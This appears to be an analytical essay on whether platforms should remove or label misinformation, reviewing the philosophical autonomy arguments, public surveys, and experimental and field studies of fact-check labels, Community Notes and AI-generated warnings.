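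The usual answer is to remove dangerous falsehoods and label the rest. Buzzell reports that Facebook's March 2020 COVID-19 policy was to leave up conspiracy theories about the origin of the virus, with warnings and reduced reach, because they didn't directly result in physical harm.

In *Public Comment for Oversight Board Content Targeting Human Rights Defender in Peru*, Gerbrandt and Howard (2025) applied the same reasoning to a post that showed mixed signs of being a threat against an activist. They argued that in ambiguous cases the decision should depend on the risk of harm, and that Meta should have removed the post because human rights defenders are in serious danger. Judging a threat doesn't involve checking a fact, as judging a false claim does, but in both cases a higher risk justifies acting on weaker evidence.

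High stakes don't always favour removal, though. Software that removes bad stroke advice may also remove a post that quotes the needle advice but tells people to call an ambulance instead. If deleting that post does as much harm as deleting the bad advice does good, the threshold at which removal is better than doing nothing rises back to 0.5.

In *Content Moderation Online*, Chiao and Harel (2023) argue that platforms should block speech in advance mainly when the forbidden content is narrowly defined, the stakes are high and people broadly agree on the rule. A false election date fits this description well, since anyone can check the date and a person who turns up a day late can't vote. Howard contrasts the same example with allegations of voter fraud, where he thinks platforms might err on the side of allowing posts because some allegations are justified.

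Chiao and Harel also point out that an imperfect filter may be better than careful review when there is far too much bad content to review. A wrongly blocked user may suffer more than someone who sees one abusive post, but abuse can become so common that it does more harm in total. This is a good argument against a system that labels a few posts and misses thousands, but software can label posts as fast as it can delete them.

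Neither labels nor removal works well for some misleading content. Buzzell discusses propaganda that presents a medical question as a partisan one, so that people distrust any expert from the "other side". These posts may contain nothing false, which leaves fact-checkers little to label. Removal would be even harder to justify, because the platform would be deleting opinions. Buzzell would rather change how platforms circulate content and which sources they promote.

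### Labels as cover for inaction

Labels let a company appear to act against misinformation while it keeps content that attracts attention. Wihbey and colleagues report that some critics see them more as public relations than as a serious attempt to deal with the problem. The Pelosi video shows why this worry is reasonable, because everyone could compare it with the original footage and Facebook had little uncertainty to cite as a reason for keeping it up. With the example numbers, labelling a post at a probability of 0.95 instead of removing it gives up 3.8 units of benefit.

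Facebook's choice could still be defended. Goldman says the video was probably protected political commentary under US law, and someone who thinks deleting political speech is harmful even when it misleads will give its removal a lower *B*. But this differs from the argument from uncertainty, and a company should say which one it is using.

In 2020 Twitter, Facebook and YouTube labelled Donald Trump's false claims about the election, then suspended his accounts after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Wihbey and colleagues call this clear evidence that the platforms' approach had failed. They blame the lack of a consistent long-term strategy more than labelling itself, and add that the bans seem to have done little to change his core supporters' beliefs. The episode is evidence against relying on last-minute labels, but it gives little reason to think that earlier removals would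 have persuaded anyone.

Publishing the rules in advance makes it harder for a platform to use labels to avoid removing posts. If it states which false claims it removes and how sure it has to be, outsiders can see when it labels a post that its own rules require it to delete.

### Who decides the costs?

Nobody knows the true values of *B* and *C*, and the people involved would choose different ones. An author may consider a wrong label on a post about their own business a disaster, while a stranger would hardly notice it. In medicine, Djulbegovic and colleagues let the patient's preferences change the threshold. But a post affects its author, its readers and sometimes a victim, and the company chooses for all of them. Goldman expects companies to put their own interests and profits first.

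Chiao and Harel argue that if officials tend to call their opponents' speech "disinformation", letting them censor disinformation is likely to do much more harm than leaving the real thing up. That would raise *C* for removal. It would raise *C* less for labels, because readers can still see what the officials objected to.

People also disagree about what counts as a benefit. Platforms usually point to reduced sharing. Wihbey and colleagues would instead ask whether users get better at recognising reliable sources and genuine experts, judged partly by what those users link to and whom they follow. On that view, the number of people who saw or shared a post would not by itself show whether the label worked.

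The case for a middle ground doesn't depend on exact numbers. Labelling is the best choice for some range of probabilities whenever *C* divided by *B* is smaller for labelling than for removal. In the example the ratio is 0.5 for labelling and 4 for removal, so the estimates could be quite far off and there would still be such a range. The range disappears if labels have almost no effect. If a correct label did 0.4 units of good instead of 4, the ratio for labelling would be 5, and the platform should leave posts alone below a probability of 0.8 and remove them above it.

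## What does a label leave to the reader's own judgement?

People defend labels partly because they leave the decision to the reader. But labels differ in how much they leave to the reader, and some measures that platforms call soft leave very little.

### What a reader can keep

When a platform acts on a post, its readers may keep up to four things:

- access to the post: they can find it and read it
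- reasons to weigh: they learn why someone thinks the post is wrong
- freedom to disregard the label: they can still read, believe and share the post
- control over labels: they choose whether labels appear, and whose

The table scores five measures as if the platform used each one alone. A bare verdict is a label such as "False information" with nothing else, and a sourced explanation describes what is wrong with the post and links to evidence.

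| Measure | Access | Reasons | Freedom to disregard | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | None | None | None | None |
| Demotion | Weak, because few feeds show the post | None | Weak, because readers don't know about it | None |
| Click-through cover | Full, after a click | Weak, usually a line of text | Full, after a click | None |
| Bare verdict | Full | Weak | Full | None |
| Sourced explanation | Full | Full | Full | None |

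Demotion leaves less to the reader's judgement than a cover does, even though a demoted post carries no warning, because readers won't look for a post they don't know they are missing.

Platforms often combine measures, which lowers the scores. When Twitter switched off plain retweets on some labelled election tweets in 2020, readers could still decide whether to believe the tweets but had less freedom to share them. Covers can also apply to whole communities. Wihbey and colleagues describe how Reddit "quarantines" communities that promote hoaxes, so that users must opt in before they see any posts there, including accurate ones.

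The last column is the same for all five labels because the platform decides when to use each one, however it is worded. Readers get control only if the platform lets them choose labels or labellers.

### The argument that listeners should judge for themselves

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon made an influential version of this argument in a 1972 article, "A Theory of Freedom of Expression". It runs roughly as follows:

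1. A government has to justify its restrictions on speech to citizens in a way that treats them as autonomous, meaning responsible for their own beliefs.
2. If people are responsible for their own beliefs, a government can't treat coming to believe something false as a harm that the speaker did to them.
3. A government therefore can't restrict speech on the ground that listeners would form false beliefs.

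On this view, a government could not ban a post against vaccination because readers might find it convincing.

Scanlon (2011), in *Why Not Base Free Speech on Autonomy or Democracy?*, calls his earlier appeal to autonomy a mistake because it is "implausibly broad". It would rule out laws against false advertising, for instance, which may protect buyers without threatening anyone's ability to think for themselves. He still accepts his earlier conclusion for public discussion about how people should govern themselves, but now because people have an important interest in making up their own minds about politics. A government with the power to suppress what it considers false would endanger that interest.

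Scanlon's later version is more useful for thinking about labels, because in it he asks whether a measure threatens or serves the audience's interests. He points out that audiences have an interest in being in a good position to decide what to think, which can include some relief from noise. A short correction with a good source could serve that interest better than an unlabelled feed. Scanlon was writing about governments, but his concern about who holds the power seems to apply also to a company that can label posts for billions of people.

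Godfrey-Smith (2026), in *Expression, Tolerance, and Autonomy*, still finds the 1972 argument useful, and his distinction between tolerance and interference helps here. He defines tolerance as not interfering, and interference as an attempt to coerce or constrain someone. Politely telling people why they are wrong is not interference but threatening them is, and hostile speech and economic pressure fall on a gradient between the two. He adds that people can interfere with listening as well as speaking, and that enough interference with listening makes speaking pointless.

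By this standard, a sourced explanation is close to polite argument, while demotion interferes with listening, even though the author can still post. But a platform's correction differs somewhat from another user's reply, because the platform can put it directly under the post, above every reply, and the author can't take it down. *Digital Platforms and Epistemic Authority* uses "epistemic authority" to mean the capacity to shape what others believe. A label may draw on that authority and persuade people because of where it appears, regardless of how good its reasons are.

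### When does a label replace a judgement?

Philosophers use the term "epistemic paternalism" for interfering with how people find things out, without consulting them, to improve what they know or believe. Some think platforms should do more of it. Castro, Pham and Rubel argue in *Epistemic Paternalism Online* that new media give users so much control over what they see that many unknowingly shut themselves in "epistemic bubbles" that leave out relevant sources. Changes to the platforms could burst some of these bubbles.

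*A puzzle of epistemic paternalism* uses the case of COVID-19 to raise a problem for this approach. Only governments and large companies have enough power to carry out such policies widely, and they seem the least suited to doing so. The paper's examples are censorship and refusing people a platform, which hide information from the public. A visible label is less worrying in this respect, since readers can see what the company has done and object.

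Some labels aren't paternalistic. *Online harm, free speech, and the 'legal but harmful' debate* (Kalliris, 2024) defines paternalism as restricting a person's autonomy for their own good. Someone who believes a post recommending a needle as a stroke treatment will probably use the needle on somebody else, so a label on that post mainly protects the patient. Labels on advice against vaccination are a mixed case because the reader's decision affects both the reader and the people around them.

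To see whether a label informs a judgement or replaces it, it helps to look at what happens when the label is wrong. In the earlier example, the matching software came close to labelling a rebuttal, a post that quoted the needle advice and then said "No it can't. Call an ambulance." Suppose the platform labels it with one of these texts:

- "False information."
- "Pricking a finger does not treat a stroke. Call an ambulance at once." A link leads to the fact-check.

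The explanation lets a reader see immediately that the post and the label agree, and that the software has made a mistake. A reader given only the verdict may conclude that calling an ambulance is the false part. They can accept or ignore the label, but have nothing to check it against.

Giving reasons also makes it easier for readers to disagree sensibly with a label, even a correct one. For example, a reader may accept that a statistic is out of date and still think the post's main point stands. A label that gives only a verdict applies to the whole post, so readers can't tell from it which sentence is wrong.

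Readers aren't fully independent even when a label gives reasons. Almost nobody can evaluate research on strokes, so most readers of the explanation will still be taking someone's word for it. Wihbey and colleagues argue that this is normal, because people learn most of what they know from others. They judge labels by whether people get better at choosing whom to believe. They therefore conclude that showing people fewer labelled posts doesn't improve their knowledge if seeing labelled falsehoods teaches them to recognise misinformation. That is an argument against the common practice of both labelling and demoting a post, but it holds only if people do learn from labels.

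A language model can write a fluent explanation with links for a wrong verdict as easily as for a right one. The explanation gives readers reasons to weigh, but they must open the links to find out whether they support the label. Experiments on over-reliance test how much people trust such explanations when the software is wrong.

### The case that soft measures reduce autonomy too

Kalliris, a legal theorist at the University of Essex, wrote about a British proposal to regulate "legal but harmful" content for adults, which appeared in drafts of the Online Safety Act but was left out of the final 2023 Act. Most critics had worried about speakers, but Kalliris thinks listeners would have lost more, because banned speakers can usually move to another platform, while listeners, who already have too much to sift through, would have to follow them there.

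He extends the argument to warnings, hidden posts and community notes, treating them all as nudges, or ways of presenting a choice that steer people without forcing them. The standard example is a cafeteria that puts unhealthy food on the top shelf. Platforms seem to have adopted the idea knowingly, and Knight Foundation's *The emerging science of content labeling* (2020) compares their labels to an application of *Nudge*, the Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein book that popularized the term.

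According to Kalliris, flagging a post often creates a default, in which the platform puts the reader in a protected position that they have to opt out of. Most people stay with defaults out of inertia, and they tend to accept what an authority tells them. Flagging therefore works by relying on people not thinking, which shows little respect for their ability to think for themselves. He adds that companies, unlike a well-meaning government, have their own interests in what people see.

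An option can also disappear in practice if it is too hard to find. Kalliris thinks removing an option may restrict autonomy even more than lying does. Someone who is lied to may discover the lie, but people often never learn that a removed option existed. This applies when a platform demotes the posts it labels, as Meta often does, because many of the readers who are supposed to decide for themselves never see the post or the label.

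A label can also stigmatise an author. After seeing one warning, readers may start to discount everything the account posts, including posts the platform never assessed. Wihbey and colleagues suspect that labels would harm some authors more than others, since readers already give less credit to some groups. They suggest that a label might discredit a young, less wealthy woman of colour more than a wealthy white man who had posted the same thing.

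Defenders of labels can answer much of this. The point about defaults applies to covers and hidden posts, where the reader has to act to see the content. It applies much less to a note under a fully visible post, because the reader has nothing to opt out of. Inertia might stop them opening the link, but they have already read the post. The remaining objection is that readers defer to authority, and a label can reduce that deference by naming its source and giving its reasons.

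Another answer is that platforms already influence readers' choices before adding any labels. Wihbey and colleagues compare platforms with libraries, some of which have tried to stay neutral about the quality of information. A library can't hold every book or display all of them equally, so librarians have to choose what to buy and where to shelve it. Platforms similarly rank posts before anyone sees them, often to increase clicks or revenue. A label therefore adds a visible influence to many invisible ones. An unlabelled feed isn't neutral, but that doesn't justify every label, since some influences are worse than others.

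Kalliris doesn't reject soft measures altogether. He thinks they are easier to justify if platforms give readers substantive information about the post and time to reflect, for instance by asking them again later what they want to do. He would also give users tools to avoid content they don't want to see. He would allow more severe measures only if the content is likely to cause severe psychological harm to the vast majority of users and the process is open enough for people to look for the removed information elsewhere.

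His objection therefore applies strongly to demotion and bare warnings, but much less to a sourced explanation under a visible post. Labels applied by topic, such as TikTok's notice on COVID-19 videos, do badly by his standard because they give viewers nothing to reflect on.

### What people say they want

Readers, whose judgement is at stake, mostly like labels. *Public Support for Misinformation Interventions Depends On Perceived Fairness, Effectiveness, and Intrusiveness* (King, Phillips and Carley, 2026) surveyed 1,010 Americans who use social media at least weekly. Each rated a random eight of ten measures against misinformation from 1 to 5 for support, fairness, effectiveness and intrusiveness. The researchers told about half of them that platforms would carry out the measures, and the rest that the government would require them.

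Participants supported labelling most, a category that covered public labels on posts and private notices to users who had posted misinformation. They gave less support to removing posts, demoting them and banning repeat offenders. Many thought bans would work fairly well but still didn't support them.

Perceived fairness predicted support best. With the other ratings held constant, support was on average 0.58 points higher when a participant rated a measure one point fairer, 0.34 points higher when they rated it one point more effective, and 0.08 points lower when they rated it one point more intrusive. These are correlations, and people may also call a measure fair because they already like it.

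King and colleagues conclude that people want agency and transparency, but their results only partly support this. The least popular measure by far was a short delay before users could post something they had barely looked at. Participants rated it the most intrusive and least fair, although it removes nothing and leaves the final decision to the user. People may value not being interrupted as much as being free to choose, which would be a reason to prefer a note under a post to a cover over it.

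The survey probably makes labels look better than automated labels would in practice. Its question described posts "verified to contain misinformation", so participants didn't have to consider accurate posts being labelled by mistake. It also described labels with information from verified sources (the sourced explanation in the table above). It didn't ask about labels that give only a verdict or labels written by AI. The participants were paid online workers, and only 28 of them were under 25.

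Support also depends on politics. With other characteristics held constant, each step from "very liberal" to "very conservative" on a five-step scale was associated with 0.3 points less support for the measures overall, or about 1.2 points out of 5 across the whole scale. Republicans gave fairness slightly more weight than Democrats did.

Northeastern University's *Liberals and conservatives agree on need for social media 'labeling'* reports on an earlier survey, in summer 2021, of more than 1,400 Americans. The survey found a similar gap, though majorities of both liberals and conservatives said platforms should label misleading posts.

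| Political leaning | Agree strongly or somewhat |
|---|---|
| Liberal | 92.1% |
| Moderate | 78.4% |
| Conservative | 60.1% |

The groups differed more over what else platforms should do. Among conservatives, 63.2% said that labelling Donald Trump's posts without banning him was enough, while more than 80% of liberals wanted something more severe. Labels may therefore be a compromise that both groups accept, even though most liberals want platforms to go further.

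Participants in the same survey trusted their own ability to spot misleading statements but not other people's. Support for labels may therefore not mean support for letting readers judge for themselves. Some participants may want labels mainly to steer other people, which is close to what critics of epistemic paternalism object to.

General attitudes to moderation may have shifted since. In October 2024, 71% of 1,089 US voters surveyed wanted platforms to prioritize preventing false claims over unrestricted expression, according to *Seeing Rising Election Misinformation, Americans Say Social Media Platforms May Bear Responsibility* (Hendrix and Lennett, 2024). *Pew Survey Shows Growing Skepticism Toward Federal Censorship of Online Speech* (Calvert, 2025) reports slightly less support for policing falsehoods among 5,123 Americans surveyed after Trump returned to office, a change the commentary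 welcomes. The two surveys used different questions, and neither result is specifically about labels.

### Letting readers choose their labellers

Bluesky, a social network with an open technical design, gives readers some of the control missing from the table's last column. Since March 2024 it has let outside groups and individuals run labelling services, called labellers, which publish tags for posts or accounts, either by hand or with software. The tags are separate from the posts, so a labeller can't edit or delete the posts themselves.

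A user who subscribes to a labeller chooses, for each of its tags, whether the app hides the tagged posts, shows them with a warning, or ignores the tag. Two people who follow the same account can therefore see the same post differently. One volunteer-run labeller tags screenshots from other social networks, which its subscribers can hide.

When readers choose which automated labellers to subscribe to, each can decide how bad a wrong label is compared with a missed one. Otherwise the company makes that choice for everyone. Someone who finds that a labeller often tags jokes or rebuttals can unsubscribe, while someone who cares more about missing a false claim can keep it. Community Notes gives less individual control, because a reader who distrusts its raters still sees the notes they approve.

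The choice of labellers has limits even on Bluesky. Users can't switch off the company's own labeller in its official app, though they can adjust what some of its tags do. The tags are short and come with a general description of the category, so a reader who chooses whose labels appear may still not learn why a labeller applied one to a particular post.

Kalliris's point about inertia suggests that most users would keep the app's default settings, which leaves the company with much of its influence. Users who do choose may pick labellers that never contradict them, so Castro and colleagues' worry about bubbles would apply to labels as well as feeds. The people most likely to believe the stroke post could easily be the ones without a medical labeller. User choice also does little for other people who depend on the reader's decision. Someone who turns off medical labels may use the needle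 on a relative who had no say in the setting.

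## Do labels change what people believe and share?

The case for labelling as a middle ground between deletion and inaction depends on labels having some effect on readers.

Researchers have tested labels mainly through survey experiments and field studies. In a survey experiment, they show people posts with or without labels and ask what they believe or would share. This can measure belief, but the setting is artificial and the sharing is hypothetical. In a field study, they follow real posts on a platform before and after a label appears, which shows what people did but usually not what they thought.

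### Survey experiments

*Misinformation warning labels are widely effective* (Martel and Rand, 2023) reviews research on labels shown with false posts. Such labels have been studied less than later corrections. Martel and Rand concluded that they reduce belief and sharing, generally across party lines. The size of the effect depends on how a platform implements the labels and what content it labels.

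Even if labels work on average, some groups may ignore them or react against them. In the United States, conservatives share more misinformation than liberals and trust fact-checkers less, so labels could fail with many of the people who most often see false posts. *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (Martel and Rand, 2024) tested this by pooling 21 experiments with 14,133 Americans. Participants read a mix of true and false headlines. A randomly chosen group saw warnings on most of the false ones, and the others saw no warnings. In ten experiments, participants were asked how accurate the headlines were, and in the other eleven they were asked about sharing them.

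| Participants | Fall in belief in false headlines | Fall in sharing of false headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 27.6% | 24.7% |
| Those who most distrust fact-checkers | 12.9% | 16.7% |

These are relative reductions. If 30 people out of 100 would believe a false headline without a label, about 22 would believe it with one. Among the most distrustful, about 26 would.

Martel's 2023 graduate thesis, *Are Fact-checks Effective Even for Those Who Distrust Fact-checkers?*, contains an earlier version of this research. He found that distrust of fact-checkers weakened the effect of labels on belief, but he found no evidence that it weakened their effect on sharing.

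The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Online Fact-Checker Labels Work* (2024) gives five possible reasons why people respond to warnings from fact-checkers they say they distrust. People may accept that one headline is false without changing their general opinion of fact-checkers. They may worry about their reputation if they share something already marked as false. Some Republicans may say they distrust fact-checkers mainly to express loyalty to their party. Others may respect fact-checkers' skill but think they choose headlines unfairly. Finally, a warning may prompt people to look at the headline again and notice what is wrong with it.

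The explanations based on reputation and on a second look would apply equally well to a label from software, because neither depends much on who issued the warning.

These experiments provide limited evidence about automated labels because the researchers put warnings only on false headlines. The labels therefore had perfect precision, and participants had no reason to learn that one could be wrong. Gifts from Meta and Google have funded some of Rand's other work.

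### The implied truth effect

Labelling some false posts may also lead readers to assume that unlabelled posts have passed a check. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) uses a mathematical model to show that even a perfectly logical reader would make this inference.

A simplified version of the model leaves out fact-checkers' mistakes. Suppose a reader thinks a headline has a probability *p* of being true, and that fact-checkers check a share *c* of all headlines and label every false one they find. An unlabelled headline is then either true or both false and unchecked, so the probability that it is true is

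*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)).

The effect of a missing label depends on what share of headlines readers think fact-checkers check. Consider a headline that a reader initially thinks is equally likely to be true or false. If the reader believes that fact-checkers check 5% of headlines, the missing label raises the perceived probability that it is true from 0.5 to only 0.51. If the reader believes they check 75%, it rises to 0.80.

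In 2017, Pennycook and colleagues tested the effect of Facebook's "disputed" tag on 5,271 Americans, who each rated 24 headlines, half of them false. One group saw no labels, and the other saw the tag on six of the twelve false headlines. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average accuracy rating of a false headline fell from 0.220 without labels to 0.187 with the tag. But the ratings of untagged headlines rose, from 0.220 to 0.229 for false ones and from 0.530 to 0.542 for true ones. These unwanted increases were about a third as large as the intended decrease. Among participants who were asked what a missing tag meant, 21.5% said someone had checked the headline and verified it.

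In a second experiment, the researchers asked 1,568 people which headlines they would consider sharing. They replaced the "disputed" tag with the word "FALSE" in red across the picture, and told participants that Snopes, a fact-checking site, had checked 75% of the headlines. In the second group, only false headlines were labelled.

| Headline | Would share, no labels | Would share, "FALSE" stamps on 12 of 16 false headlines |
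|---|---|---|
| False, stamped | | 16.1% |
| False, not stamped | 29.8% | 36.2% |
| True, not stamped | 40.9% | 44.5% |

The stamps still lowered average willingness to share the 16 false headlines, from 29.8% to about 21%, because the researchers stamped most of them. Willingness to share fell by 13.7 points for stamped false headlines and rose by 6.4 points for unstamped ones. If those effects stayed the same, a platform would have to label about 32% of its false posts before labels reduced overall sharing of false posts.

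That figure is probably too high for a real platform, because these participants had been told that Snopes checked three out of four headlines. By the formula above, a missing label should barely affect readers who think fact-checkers check very few posts. The extra trust also isn't all harmful, since true posts gain from it too.

The experiment also tested whether labels backfire when people want to believe a headline. Warnings reduced willingness to share false headlines that suited a participant's politics from 33.7% to 16.7%. Willingness to share false headlines that didn't suit their politics fell less, from 26.0% to 14.7%.

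#### Labelling true posts as well

A third group in the same experiment saw "FALSE" stamps on most of the false headlines and "TRUE" stamps on most of the true ones. When both stamps are used, an unstamped headline must be unchecked. True and false headlines are then equally likely to go unstamped, so (1 − *c*) cancels out of the formula and the probability stays at *p*.

People reacted as the model predicts. The implied truth effect slightly reversed, so participants were a little less willing to share unstamped headlines than people who saw no stamps. The "FALSE" stamps worked about as well as before, and "TRUE" stamps raised willingness to share true headlines from 40.9% to 46.0%.

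Platforms would find it hard to label true stories "TRUE". Fact-checkers have little reason to spend time confirming ordinary true stories, and claim matching can apply a "true" verdict to other posts only if someone has already reached one. Labeling a false post "TRUE" by mistake could also do more harm than leaving it unlabeled.

Automation could make the implied truth effect better or worse. Software that catches more misleading posts leaves fewer of them unlabelled. But readers who know that software scans every post may assume that nearly all misleading posts get labelled, and so find a missing label more reassuring. The effect would then do the most harm with new rumours, which matching software can't catch. A platform could reduce the problem by telling readers which posts its software can't assess.

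### What happens to real posts on X

Community Notes has given researchers the best opportunity to study labels outside a survey, because X publishes its notes and ratings. When X introduced the notes, it reported that people in its own randomised test who saw a note were 25% to 34% less likely to like or repost the post. This kind of test measures individual decisions but not how far a post travels, since each person who declines to repost it also prevents others from seeing it.

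In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) followed 40,078 posts from March to June 2023. Volunteers had proposed notes on all of them, but only 6,757 received a visible note. For each of these, the researchers built a "synthetic control", a weighted average of posts whose notes never became visible. They chose the weights so that the average closely tracked the noted post's views, likes, replies and reposts until the note appeared. The estimated effect of the note is the gap between the post and its synthetic control after that point.

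| Measure | Change after the note appeared | Change over the post's whole life |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | −46.1% | −11.6% |
| Likes | −44.1% | −13.3% |
| Replies | −21.9% | −6.9% |
| Views | −13.5% | −5.5% |

The first column counts only activity after the note, and the second also counts activity before it. The average post would have had 2,234 reposts without a note and had 1,975 with one. The two percentages imply that about three quarters of the reposts had already happened when the note appeared.

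After a note appeared, reposts fell much more than views did, so reduced reach can't explain the whole drop. A post had about 38% fewer reposts per view than it would otherwise have had, which means readers who saw it were less willing to pass it on.

Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, estimated that community fact-checking notes reduced reposts of misleading posts by 62.0%. They started from 237,677 posts published between October 2022 and June 2024. They matched each post that had a visible note with a similar post that didn't, using characteristics such as the author's followers and the topic, and compared how reposts of the two changed. For example, if a noted post falls from 100 reposts an hour to 19, while its match falls from 100 to 50 as people lose interest, the note's effect is the difference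 between 19 and 50, a 62% reduction.

Like the 46.1%, this figure excludes reposts made before the note appeared. The two studies differ mostly because they cover different periods. Slaughter and colleagues report that Chuai and colleagues' estimates for the same four months of 2023 ranged from 45.6% to 55.2%. Over the longer period, the estimated effect rose from 24.5% in the programme's first month to 70.5% by the end.

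Both studies compare noted posts with posts whose proposed notes raters had not approved. Some of the comparison posts may have been accurate, and accurate posts might spread differently from misleading ones. To account for this, Slaughter and colleagues repeated their analysis using only comparison posts whose notes had scored highly with raters, and their conclusions didn't change. They also treated each note as if it had appeared an hour earlier than it did, and found no effect during that hour.

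#### Notes that arrive too late

Chuai and colleagues found that the median visible note appeared 18.1 hours after the post. On average, posts with visible notes received half of the reposts from their first 36 hours within 6.25 hours. Slaughter and colleagues divided the posts they studied into four equal groups by how quickly the note arrived.

| Time from post to visible note | Fall in reposts after the note | Fall in total reposts |
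|---|---|---|
| 1 to 12 hours | 49.6% | 24.9% |
| 12 to 23 hours | 44.1% | 12.3% |
| 23 to 47 hours | 38.8% | 4.3% |
| More than 47 hours | 6.2% | 0.1% |

The slowest notes may have drawn attention to old posts. Posts in the slowest group gained 13.6% more views and 27.0% more replies after the note than expected without it, although likes and reposts still fell.

The strongest argument for automating labels is speed. Matching software can label a copy of a known falsehood when someone uploads it, and AI note writers can draft a note without waiting for a volunteer. But an immediate label may not cut total reposts by as much as half, because the first readers may be harder to influence than later ones. Slaughter and colleagues found that notes reduced direct reposts of the original less than they shortened the chains of people reposting from one another. This fits the idea that notes have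 less effect on an author's own followers, who may agree with the author or feel loyal to them.

Notes reduced reposts of right-leaning posts by 55.1% and of left-leaning posts by 41.8%, although earlier research had suggested that conservatives respond less to corrections. Reposts also fell more when notes used simple language, by 47.4% for notes a ten-year-old could read compared with 38.8% for notes above a tenth-grade reading level. The researchers warn that these are associations, so the simpler notes may just have been on clearer falsehoods.

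Chuai and colleagues estimated that a visible note also roughly doubled the odds that an author would delete the post. In their data, authors deleted 17.3% of posts with visible notes and 9.8% of the others. A label can therefore lead to a post's removal by its author.

Neither study shows whether readers believed the posts less. People may stop reposting something because sharing it would embarrass them, while still privately agreeing with it. Because views fell only modestly, most people who would have seen the false claim still saw it. Slaughter and colleagues point out that exposure can make a claim more believable later, even to someone who doubted it at first. They also couldn't test for an implied truth effect, because they had no data on how readers judged posts without notes.

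### Does it matter if the warning comes from software?

The field studies examined notes that people wrote, and most of the survey experiments used labels from fact-checkers. Readers might react differently to AI-generated warnings.

Horne (2024), in *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?*, directly compared four sources of warnings. In May 2023 he recruited 2,049 American users of Facebook or Twitter. Each scrolled through eight posts, four of them false, and rated how much they trusted each post and how likely they were to share it. One group saw no labels. In the other groups, the false posts had warnings from an AI tool, fact-checkers, other users or the platform itself. The table shows how much each warning lowered the average score for false posts, on a scale from −1 to 1.

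| Source of the warning | Fall in trust | Fall in willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| AI tool | 0.160 | 0.068 |
| Fact-checkers | 0.127 | 0.072 |
| Other users | 0.117 | 0.045 (not statistically significant) |
| The platform | 0.108 | 0.070 |

All four warnings reduced trust. The AI warning reduced it most, but the difference between it and the other warnings was small and was no longer statistically significant after Horne corrected for the number of comparisons. The differences in sharing were even smaller. Participants were already unwilling to share most posts, so the warnings could not lower their willingness much further.

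In Horne's study, the AI label did clearly better than the other labels among people with low trust in news organisations, who made up at least half of the sample. It lowered their trust in false posts by 0.471 standard deviations (a unit based on how much individual answers vary), compared with 0.213 for the fact-checker label and 0.198 for the label from other users. The platform's label had no statistically significant effect on this group's trust. Among people with more trust in news, the AI label did no better than the others.

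This matters because people who distrust journalists are the hardest to reach with conventional fact-checks. But the sample was younger, more liberal and better educated than the country as a whole. Horne also labeled only false posts, so participants never saw the AI tool make a mistake.

Lim and Perrault found weaker effects in their experiment with automated warnings. They told 200 Americans to imagine a feed in which a computer program checked the posts, and showed each person four false political posts, two of them labelled "This post may be false". In 400 responses to each kind of post, participants chose to comment on labelled posts about 80 times and unlabelled ones about 100 times. They liked labelled posts about 32 times and unlabelled ones about 30 times. They shared labelled posts 10 times and unlabelled ones 15 times, a difference too small to rule out chance.

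The researchers then showed labels that gave the program's main reason. Participants shared about 30 of the 400 posts whose label said they were spreading widely and quickly, three times as many as with the plain warning. They may have read the label as a sign that the post was popular. Everyone saw the plain warning first, which could also explain some of the increase. The result is still a reason to be cautious about labels that report whatever signal the software used.

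Machine-learning warnings may work better when they explain the program's decision. Lim and Perrault describe an earlier experiment in which a machine-learning warning did worse than a warning from human fact-checkers. When the researchers added a graph of the factors behind the program's decision, the participants who saw it were better than any other group at telling real news from fake.

#### What people say and what they do

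People express a different preference when asked directly. *Journalistic interventions matter* (Jia and Lee, 2024) reports a March 2022 survey that asked 1,003 American adults how effective labels from four sources were and how much confidence they had in them. It combines the answers into a score from 1 to 7.

| Source of the label | Average score |
|---|---|
| Fact-checkers | 4.24 |
| News media | 4.12 |
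| Algorithms | 4.02 |
| Other users | 3.88 |

Fact-checkers scored significantly higher than algorithms, which came third but didn't differ significantly from the news media or other users. Republicans gave all four sources lower scores than Democrats did, and people who relied on algorithms to find news thought better of algorithmic labels.

The survey and Horne's experiment seem to conflict because they measured different things. Jia and Lee's respondents rated all four sources, which invites comparison, and people comparing sources may reasonably prefer a professional to a program. Horne's participants saw only one kind of warning and responded to the post, so they only had to decide whether to trust a claim that had been flagged as false. The word "false" may account for most of a warning's effect, whatever its source.

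Timing could also matter, because ChatGPT appeared between the two studies and may have changed many people's impressions of what an AI tool can do. Jia and Lee also note earlier evidence that people tend to see machine decisions as more objective and less political than human ones. This tendency could explain why the AI label worked so well among people who thought journalists were biased.

The evidence doesn't establish that AI is the better source of labels. Horne cites an experiment by Yaqub and colleagues in which fact-checkers' labels discouraged sharing the most and AI labels the least. The source usually seems to make a small difference, and which source works better seems to depend on the audience and on what the researchers measure.

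In experiments by Ji and Zhang, described in the review article *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, people also judged content and source differently. They found AI-written corrections more persuasive than human ones in logic and emotional appeal, but considered the source less credible. Labeling a correction "AI-written" made it less persuasive, even when a person had written it.

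On X this penalty would mostly affect the raters, since other readers see a note's AI-origin label only if they open its detail page.

### When the label is wrong

Almost all the evidence that labels work comes from correct labels. If readers also follow incorrect labels, those labels do harm.

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, gave people ChatGPT's assessments of political headlines. ChatGPT identified 90% of the false headlines, but its assessments didn't make participants better at telling true headlines from false ones, whereas fact-checks by people did. Participants believed true headlines less when ChatGPT wrongly labeled them false, and believed false headlines more when it gave an unsure verdict.

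The second error is a problem for cautious labels, because readers may take a notice saying "we couldn't verify this" as a sign that a false claim has survived an attempt to disprove it. Software that can't reach a verdict should perhaps show no label, just as Li and Bakker's system writes no note when it lacks enough evidence.

In PsyPost's *ChatGPT fact checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines, study finds*, DeVerna cautions that the experiment used an outdated version of ChatGPT and showed people only one response. Newer models should make fewer mistakes, but they won't necessarily change how readers react to a mistake, which the experiment also measured.

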